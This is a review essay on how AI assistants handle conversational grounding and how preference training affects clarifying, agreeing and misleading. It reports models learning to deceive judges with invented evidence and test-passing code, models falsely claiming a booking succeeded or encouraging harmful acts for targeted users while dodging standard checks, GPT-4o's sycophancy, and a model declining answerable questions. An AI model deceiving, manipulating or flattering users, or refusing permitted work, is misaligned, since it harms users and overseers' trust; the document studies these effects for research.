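Readers of the original messages rejected 22% of the wrong moves and 21% of the correct ones, so their rejections had little to do with whether the model was right. If users are equally poor at spotting a wrong reading, then $q$ in the earlier calculation is far below the level at which answering at once is safe. Even readers who saw the board rejected only 70% of the wrong moves, short of the 89% the example required for two equally likely readings. However, the costs in that example were invented, and the six months' rent at stake there matters more than a misplaced puzzle piece.

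This is also the closest evidence here on the overhearer inference, because the readers' task was like a preference rater's. They read a recorded conversation and judged the latest response, and they could not tell whether the model had understood. But there is no sign that taking part would have helped, since the people who had originally played the helper without seeing the board made few corrections themselves. Neither group knew which piece the model had placed.

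A precise description of the piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without the need for a question. An assistant can do the same in a chat by stating its interpretation, for example by starting its answer to the tenant with "since you rent month to month". Raters could reward this one response at a time, because they can read the interpretation in the response. Rewarding expressions of doubt is riskier. Doubt helped when the researchers, who knew the answers, placed it on wrong moves. When they placed it according to the model's own uncertainty, readers rejected many more correct moves and were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than readers who saw only the description.

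Models also have trouble passing information to one another. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used a simulated building game in which up to three directors tell a builder where to place blocks. A single builder that could see all the plans completed 92% of the structure using GPT-4.1-mini and 93% using GPT-5.4-mini. When it had to rely on directors for instructions, it completed 40% and 46%, although every model could still see all the plans.

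Communication accounts for only part of this gap. The lone builder also received a list of three correct moves at each step, and VanderHoeven and colleagues do not describe giving that list to the teams. Their result still shows that models can fail to coordinate even when they all have the same information.

### Agreement that hides a difference

In a puzzle, a misunderstanding eventually shows up as a misplaced piece, but most conversations have no such check. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The engineer agrees, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong, but the engineer then spends a week on PyTorch when the lead meant an older system written in a different language.

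Liu and colleagues look for unnoticed disagreements by having a model write multiple-choice questions about what the participants in a meeting agreed. Each participant answers alone, and differing answers point to a possible disagreement. The team tried this after 18 real work meetings with 43 participants, who then judged whether each difference was a real disagreement that the meeting had missed. Questions from a small model trained for the purpose uncovered 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for questions from GPT-5.4. Together, the three models in the trial found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. Some of these may have been points that nobody had considered until a question raised them.

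They also built 300 artificial test conversations with known disagreements hidden in each. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of a model's questions that reveal a hidden disagreement with the share of hidden disagreements that the questions reveal. Working from the transcript alone, GPT-5.4 scored 32% when it listed possible disagreements and 49.5% when it wrote questions for the participants. It scored 82% when it also received the participants' private goals and assumptions. With the same information, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 28% to 76%, well above GPT-5.4's scores without it.

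A rater who scores a whole conversation sees more than one who scores a single response, but neither sees what the participants left unsaid. If the reward is meant to encourage both sides to take the same things as settled, questioning each of them separately is a better test than reading a longer transcript. Asking the tenant when her last rent payment was due would have revealed the problem in a few seconds.

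However, training on examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28% to 52%, even with only the transcript available at test time. This is some evidence that better raters could solve part of the problem. The meetings were also between people, and nobody has shown that disagreements stay hidden as often in conversations with assistants.

### What an assistant remembers as agreed

Some assistants now keep notes from one conversation to the next, which creates another way to lose common ground. Suppose an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches for two users. One says yes, and the other changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second what to do.

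Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether assistants make this distinction. They wrote 160 scenarios in five versions each, 800 tests in all, and placed them in histories of 18 conversations spread over several months. In the main comparison, an assistant got credit only if it both acted when the user had accepted a proposal and asked first in the matching case where the user had ignored it. They tested four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, with four memory systems.

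The best combination passed 23% of these paired tests, while an assistant that ignored the history and flipped a coin between acting and asking would pass 25%. Access to the full history hardly helped, with scores from 3% to 14%. With that access, the models were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if they had once proposed it and the user had ignored it than if they had never proposed it.

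Chen and colleagues found that the notes made by two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, were often wrong. When these assistants kept an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

Understanding an offer is different from agreeing to it, so this benchmark need not conflict with Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, who treat moving on as a normal way of accepting what someone has said. A user who changes the subject has probably understood the offer about sales pitches, which is enough to continue the conversation but not to send messages in the user's name. The distinction is harder to draw in real chats, where Chen and colleagues estimated that users accepted 41% of assistants' proposals only implicitly and did not take up another 24% at all. The models treated these two situations much alike.

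Developers can fix part of this without changing how they train the model. Chen and colleagues added a record of which proposals the user had accepted, and a check against it before any important action. DeepSeek-Flash's score with the full history rose from 6% to 56%, and Qwen's from 13% to 49%. The models already had the relevant messages but needed help to act on them.

### Grounding acts in real chats

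Laboratory tasks force people to coordinate, but many real requests need little discussion. So Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of people using AI systems for their own purposes. The logs included about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,000 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person asks for help with tasks such as bookings and another plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the grounding acts in every message.

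Users sought or offered clarification in 6% of their messages, and the AI systems in 2% of theirs. Users followed up on what the other side had written 15.6 times as often as the AI systems did. In 45% of their responses, the systems gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which Shaikh and colleagues call over-responding.

These figures fit the claim that assistants leave grounding to users, but they mostly compare users with assistants, who have different roles. A user requesting something has more reason to write "can you make it longer?" than the assistant supplying it. Comparing AI systems with human assistants is fairer, and the human assistants in MultiWOZ sought clarification in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the AI systems.

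Other measures do show a gap between human assistants and AI systems. The people who used human assistants followed up only 1.7 times as often as the assistants did, and the human assistants over-responded in 5% of their messages. Corrections and rewordings made up 7% of users' messages to human assistants and about 23% of their messages to AI systems. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since a request for a cheap hotel leaves less room for misunderstanding than a request for a cover letter.

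Over-responding is not always a fault. A human assistant has to type every word, while a model can cover three interpretations of a request with little extra effort. If the user can quickly find the right one, a long answer may take less joint effort than a clarifying question and a reply. But if the user has to read the whole answer, the work has only moved from writing to reading.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Shaikh and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human judgments on 108 messages and found fairly good agreement, but only seven of those messages were clarifications. Early on, the human annotators disagreed mostly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. A difference between 2% and 6% is therefore less certain than the size of the collection suggests.

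### Do early misunderstandings cause later ones?

Shaikh and colleagues also found that communication problems tend to continue once they start. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message was a correction, a rewording or a restart was 0.12 at the beginning of a conversation, but 0.30 if the user's previous message was also one of these. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Some users gave up on the conversation and tried again in a new one. About 11% of WildChat sessions from returning users began with a repair or rewording of something the user had asked within the previous half hour.

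Shaikh and colleagues describe the failures as compounding, which suggests that early failures cause later ones. If so, ratings of single responses will undervalue a response that prevents the first misunderstanding. But the same numbers could also arise because some requests are harder than others.

Suppose a fifth of conversations are hard, with a 40% chance of a correction at every message, and the rest are easy, with a 5% chance. The overall chance is then

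$$0.2 \times 0.40 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.12,$$

as in WildChat. A correction makes it more likely that the conversation is a hard one, so the chance of a second correction straight after a first is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.40^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2}{0.12} \approx 0.28.$$

This is close to the observed 0.30, although no correction in this example affects the next. Researchers would have to vary an early response in the same conversation and see what follows to separate the two explanations. They cannot tell from the logs alone how much of the later trouble a better first response would have prevented.

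### Testing whether an assistant asks when it should

To compare models, Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. For some messages an assistant should ask a clarifying question, for others it should add a follow-up question, and for the rest it should just answer. The seven models they tested chose correctly 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from choosing among the three options at random.

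The score looks worse than chance because the models almost never asked anything. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. In the test set, 139 of 578 messages needed no question, so a program that never asked would score 24%. The benchmark therefore measured the habit of not asking, which all the models shared. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. The puzzle results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that the habit has since weakened, though unevenly.

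Whether the habit is a mistake depends on how reliable the labels are. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a user's opening message alone, how that user would continue the conversation. Given one message that led to a certain kind of continuation and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then kept only the messages it had predicted correctly, and from those chose the ones with the most confident predictions. The selected labels are therefore more reliable than one would expect from the 61% figure, but each is still based on what one user did after one response.

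RIFTS labels some messages as calling for a clarifying question. This label is convincing when a user pastes in a block of code with no instructions, because the assistant needs to ask what they want. It is debatable for "What causes tailbone pain?", since the assistant could reasonably answer with a short list of common causes and could end by asking about a recent fall.

Shaikh and colleagues also used a forecaster to instruct a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask. The model's score rose to 54%, far above every other model's. This shows that a simple instruction can change whether a model asks, without retraining. It is weaker evidence that the model asks at the right moments, because both the instructions and the labels came from similar forecasters.

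Another difficulty is that RIFTS takes many of its examples from users who noticed the misunderstanding, as anyone who corrects the assistant has. When users always notice, the earlier arithmetic makes answering at once slightly better than asking. The tenant never corrected anything, so a benchmark built from users' visible reactions would have no basis for marking her first message as one that needed a question.

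## Experiments on what per-response preference training does to a model

Logs of finished assistants do not show which stage of training made them reluctant to ask questions, so researchers compare a model before and after preference training, or train copies of it on different rewards. Most of these experiments use small open models. The best-known case outside the laboratory is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI trained with a changed reward and withdrew in April 2025.

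A reward can be flawed because judges see too little of the conversation, or because they score a response by how much it pleases or convinces them. Both problems could arise in the tenant's conversation, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Grounding acts before and after training

Shaikh and five co-authors ran the most direct test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. Before each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message, so they could compare its message with the one the person had written.

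GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and a clarifying question in 3%. The model asked follow-up questions in 11% of its messages and never asked for clarification.

A count does not reveal whether the model asks at the right moments, so the team also used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

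$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the person and the model agree on whether to use a grounding act, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each used grounding acts at the same overall rate but at random moments. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Someone who asks follow-up questions in 28% of messages and a model that asks them in 11% would agree 67% of the time by chance, mostly because neither usually asks. Their kappa was 0.12, meaning they agreed 71% of the time.

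People do not agree perfectly either. When pairs of therapists and counsellors independently continued the same 50 conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgments. It was 0.48 for clarifying questions, but these came up only four times. So a model that responds differently from one person has not necessarily made a mistake.

The team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in the usual order to find out which stage of training was responsible. They saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers, and found no clear trend in agreement. They then trained the version that agreed best with people using DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of machine-made preference judgments. Agreement fell across the ten versions saved during this stage. The correlation between the amount of DPO training and agreement,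 measured by kappa, was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions.

These correlations describe how steadily agreement fell, not how far. The rates and kappas for the emotional-support conversations give a better idea of the size:

| Grounding act | People's rate | Rate after fine-tuning | Rate after DPO | Kappa after fine-tuning | Kappa after DPO |
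|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

In this experiment, DPO made follow-up questions rarer but acknowledgments and clarifying questions more common, and the share of messages with any of these three grounding acts rose from about 33% to 36%. The model's choice of when to use them became less like people's, but this change is small compared with the margins of error, which are about 0.08 either way for follow-up questions. Starting from the best of ten versions also made a decline in the score more likely, since part of that version's high score was probably luck.

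A comparison of Llama 7B models trained on real people's preferences is more convincing. Average kappa was 39% lower after PPO and 42.5% lower after DPO than in the fine-tuned model. The rates fell less, by an average of 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO, and clarifying questions became slightly more common after PPO.

The preference data suggest one reason for the decline. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. This gap is consistent with judges of single responses undervaluing questions. But the team counted every question, whatever its purpose, and the rejected responses may have been worse in other ways. The team also did not train a model on longer stretches of conversation for comparison, so they could not tell whether such a model would have kept asking questions.

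Instructing GPT-3.5 to use all three grounding acts was not enough to make its questions match people's. It put follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, one and a half times as often as people did. Its agreement with people on these questions rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26, but it asked few clarifying questions, and those matched people's no better than chance.

### Newer models and rewards for asking

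These models are now old, and newer ones vary more. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice, but some models now have the opposite problem. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that subtracts points for unnecessary turns, K2-Think V2 often gave the user the right answer eventually, but took so many turns that its total score was strongly negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 came closest to the best possible balance between asking and answering.

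The reward can push a model toward answering or toward holding back. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline questions that it could not answer as they stood, and to clarify the problem. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became very good at handling unanswerable ones but also declined many that it could have answered. Adding the penalty restored most of those answers but made the model somewhat worse at refusing and clarifying. This supports the view that developers can teach a model to hold back by rewarding single responses, provided they can tell which questions are answerable, which is difficult for the tenant's first question.

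None of this work repeats the before-and-after comparison on a current model. The evidence that preference training itself worsens the timing of grounding acts still comes mainly from seven-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than today's assistants.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured human approval of models' answers separately from the answers' correctness. The models either answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for their choice, or wrote a program to solve a given problem. The team trained them on rewards meant to resemble human judgment. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on ratings of such arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded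 programs for passing the two easiest tests, because human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests of their own.

Next, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
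|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. Evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer and wrote more tests. But the models had learned to invent authoritative-looking quotations and statistics, to argue consistently for wrong answers, and to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

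The team also trained models with a reward given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Both kinds of training rewarded one response at a time and differed in what the reward measured, so rewarding single responses cannot by itself explain why the other models misled people.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), but the program cut them to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. These conditions prevent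 a model from learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the story again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

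The critique repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations. The programming result is still in doubt for a similar reason: the code cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team defended the missing information as realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long article either.

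Both sides have a point. A developer who has the story would normally show it to the model and the judge, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about what a model learns when nobody in the training loop can check the facts. This situation is common in conversation, as when only the tenant has her lease. But an assistant can ask the tenant about her lease, whereas the model in the experiment could not ask for the rest of the story.

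A response can also mislead without containing anything false, as the first answer to the tenant did, so fact-checking each sentence would not catch it. This is called paltering, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists it among the behaviours that RLHF can encourage, along with empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

### How raters' bias reaches the model

Most judges can check some answers but not others, so the results of preference training depend heavily on which mistakes they tend to make. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate what happens when judges favour sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false belief.

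In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Suppose that a share $p$ of the original model's responses agree with the false belief, and that all of these score $\Delta$ points higher than the responses that correct it. The share $p'$ after training then satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

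If the original model agrees 20% of the time, and both $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are 0.5, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, the trained model agrees less than 3% of the time. A small bias in the reward therefore matters most where the original model was unsure what to do. Real scores also vary within each group, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average.

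Shapira and colleagues looked for this bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess, and had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Sycophancy rose on these questions as the team generated more responses and kept the one with the highest score, and it fell on the remaining questions.

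Preference training pushes a model towards whichever answers the reward model scores higher on a given question, so it does not always push towards agreement. On most of these questions, the reward model gave true answers the higher scores.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. This would correct the reward while still scoring single responses, but it requires reliably detecting that the user believes something false and that the response goes along with it. The tenant never stated her false belief, so a detector would have had little evidence of it.

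They also suspect that the bias is stronger when raters write the prompts themselves, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will prefer the answer that confirms it. If they are right, that is a reason to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers, even though an outside rater lacks some of what the prompt's writer knows.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies collect ratings from users, mostly as a thumbs up or thumbs down on one response. Users don't compare two responses, as raters do in per-response preference training, but they judge an equally short part of the conversation.

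Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one scenario, a user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool fails with an error the user cannot see. These users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather. In another scenario, the model acted as a therapy chatbot and learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or hurt someone, because those users rewarded encouragement.

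When only 2% of users in the therapy scenario rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from information about their character. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change because the model behaved badly only with those users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not always. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

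The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the experiments are evidence of what a model can learn from this kind of feedback, not of how common the feedback is. The result for 2% of users therefore matters, because it does not depend on most people rewarding bad advice.

A milder case involved real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and endorsed their doubts and anger. Lambert gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

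OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

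OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed to the problem. It is easier to explain why testing missed the problem. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, and a trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has become too good at winning approval.

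### A longer stretch, still judged by approval

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help in cases like the tenant's, since she will stop being satisfied when her landlord demands the rent. But someone who makes a poor decision on flattering advice may never learn that better advice was available, and would then stay satisfied however long OpenAI kept measuring.

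One scenario from Williams and colleagues shows how a later judgment can go wrong. A simulated user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, decides, and then continues the conversation. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it reflects a familiar problem, since the damage comes only after the user has enjoyed the experience and rated it. The hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose therefore depends on whether the rater looks far enough ahead.

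Williams and colleagues also trained on conversations of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. However, training was unstable at that length, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve, so the result does not mean that training on longer conversations is safe.

Clarifying questions can also win approval. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person received one good answer and two that broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by recommending an apartment that was too expensive. Anyone could find the mistakes by comparing the answers with the task description.

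People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers as they stood, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. Zheng and colleagues tailored the answers to the preferences people had given, so the effect may come partly from the tailoring. Either way, rewarding the assistant for asking questions, or for how satisfied people were afterwards, would have favoured the version whose mistakes people were less likely to catch.

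## Tests that spread one task over several turns

People rarely put everything an assistant needs into one message. Researchers can measure the effect by taking a task with a known answer and giving a model the same information either all at once or one piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) built the best-known test of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, and every model they tried did worse when the information came in pieces. Some researchers blame training that rewards the next response, but the test compares only finished models, so it does not rule out other explanations.

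### One instruction in pieces

One of the tasks is a school arithmetic problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt every hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first always gives the overall request, here "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The other four cover the sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. At each turn it picks the remaining piece that best fits the conversation and reveals only that piece, reworded.

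Suppose the fact about melting comes last. After the fourth piece, a model that treats the problem as complete will divide 60 by 20 and answer 3 hours. When the melting is added, it should start again. If it patches its old answer instead, it may calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours, which is wrong even though the conversation now contains all the facts.

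The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has revealed every piece of the task. A wrong guess carries no direct penalty, so a model that makes more guesses has more chances to be right.

The team prepared 600 instructions of six kinds: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. They ran 15 models on each instruction ten times per condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. In their summary, average performance fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces over several turns. The relative loss averaged over every model and task was 39%, larger than the roughly 28% implied by a fall from 90% to 65%. GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

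Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so cutting up the instructions did little harm in itself. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the instructions were spread over only two turns. But they translated a document about as well as before when it arrived two sentences at a time, so the number of turns was not the main problem either. They could translate new sentences without changing the earlier translation, whereas the detail about melting changes the whole solution to Jay's problem.

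### Lost ability and lost reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues took the scores $S$ from ten runs of the same instruction and computed

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. They call $A$ aptitude, roughly the score in a good run, and $U$ unreliability, the distance between a good run and a bad one.

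Suppose a model solves nine of ten instructions every time when it gets each one whole, but succeeds in 60% of conversations when it gets them in pieces. It might now solve six instructions every time and the other four never, so that its aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. Or it might solve each of the same nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten, so that its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

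The results were closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures may understate the loss of ability. On the four of six tasks where answers are marked only right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds in eight. A model whose success rate dropped from 100% to 30% on every instruction would therefore show no loss of aptitude. It is safer to conclude that models can often still solve the task in conversation, but much less dependably.

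Making the models less random did not make them reliable when instructions were split across turns. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 to 3 when it received the whole instruction at once, but stayed at about 30 when it received the instruction in pieces. A small difference in an early response can change the rest of the conversation.

### How newer models score

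Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured gaps of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o.

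Progress has been uneven. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that on the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-5.2 fell further (from 93% to 49%) than GPT-4o-mini (from 87% to 54%).

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models, the latest from September 2026. They class the trouble with multi-turn instructions as weakened, meaning the effect has shrunk but more than a fifth of it remains. In a related test, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) spread questions over several turns for models that look up documents, and one model kept almost all of its single-turn performance. The drop is therefore not inevitable, but companies do not publish enough about their training to show what reduced it.

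### Why the scores fall

The explanation that most directly implicates preference training is that models commit to an early guess. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 31 in conversations where they first tried to answer during the first fifth, and 64 in those where they waited until the last fifth. But the models chose when to answer, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in difficulty.

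Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive answers. This fits the UltraFeedback data, in which preferred responses contained fewer questions than rejected ones. But they did not compare models before and after that training.

If models recover badly from wrong guesses, the earlier calculation about asking and answering also changes. It assumed that a user who corrected the assistant always got the right answer on the next turn. Suppose instead that this happens with probability $c$, and that users always notice a wrong reading. Answering at once is then worth

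$$\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(c - 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.5c,$$

compared with 0.80 for asking. Asking is now better whenever $c$ is below 0.9, even though it was slightly worse when recovery was certain. This still assumes that the assistant makes good use of the reply to its question, which these tests also put in doubt.

A wrong guess can harm later responses because it stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before each one. In one experiment, Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o scored 59% without this message, 77% with it, and 91% when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. The last two conditions differed only in the earlier turns, yet their scores were 14 points apart. Correct Python programs were also 27% longer when the instructions had arrived in pieces, perhaps because they kept code from earlier attempts. Laban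 and colleagues advise users who aren't making progress to collect their requirements and start a new conversation.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own words more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all the model's earlier responses with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last response again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average gap for their five models. Replacing the responses with filler of the same length worked equally well in a smaller sample, so the benefit did not come from the conversation being shorter.

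Although the average effect was small, the edit raised scores by 22 points on commands to other software and lowered them by 13 on Python functions, where an early draft may be useful. Li and colleagues then replaced one response at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of these conversations. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and because they had chosen conversations with poor results, some would probably have improved on a second try anyway.

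These edits cannot show what would have happened if the model had responded better from the start, because the user would then have replied differently. They suggest that a model's earlier responses are only part of the problem, and that a developer should not delete them all. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, instead trained a model to respond in the middle of a conversation as it would if its earlier responses were absent. Together with similar training for the final answer, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 53% to 66% when the task was given in pieces.

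Liu and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the user's intent is ambiguous. People leave out details, and a model assumes what an average user would want. In their notation, the uncertainty $H(I_t \mid C_t)$ about the intent $I_t$ stays high because the conversation $C_t$ lacks those details. They conclude that larger models and better training cannot close the gap.

This fits the tenant's conversation well, since she never mentioned her lease. It fits the snowball problem well only until the last turn. By then the user has supplied every fact, so missing information can't explain a model's failure.

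Their remedy also supports this conclusion. They added a second model, a mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. They wrote general rules to guide the mediator's rewriting by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions, using five examples from each task.

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
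|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
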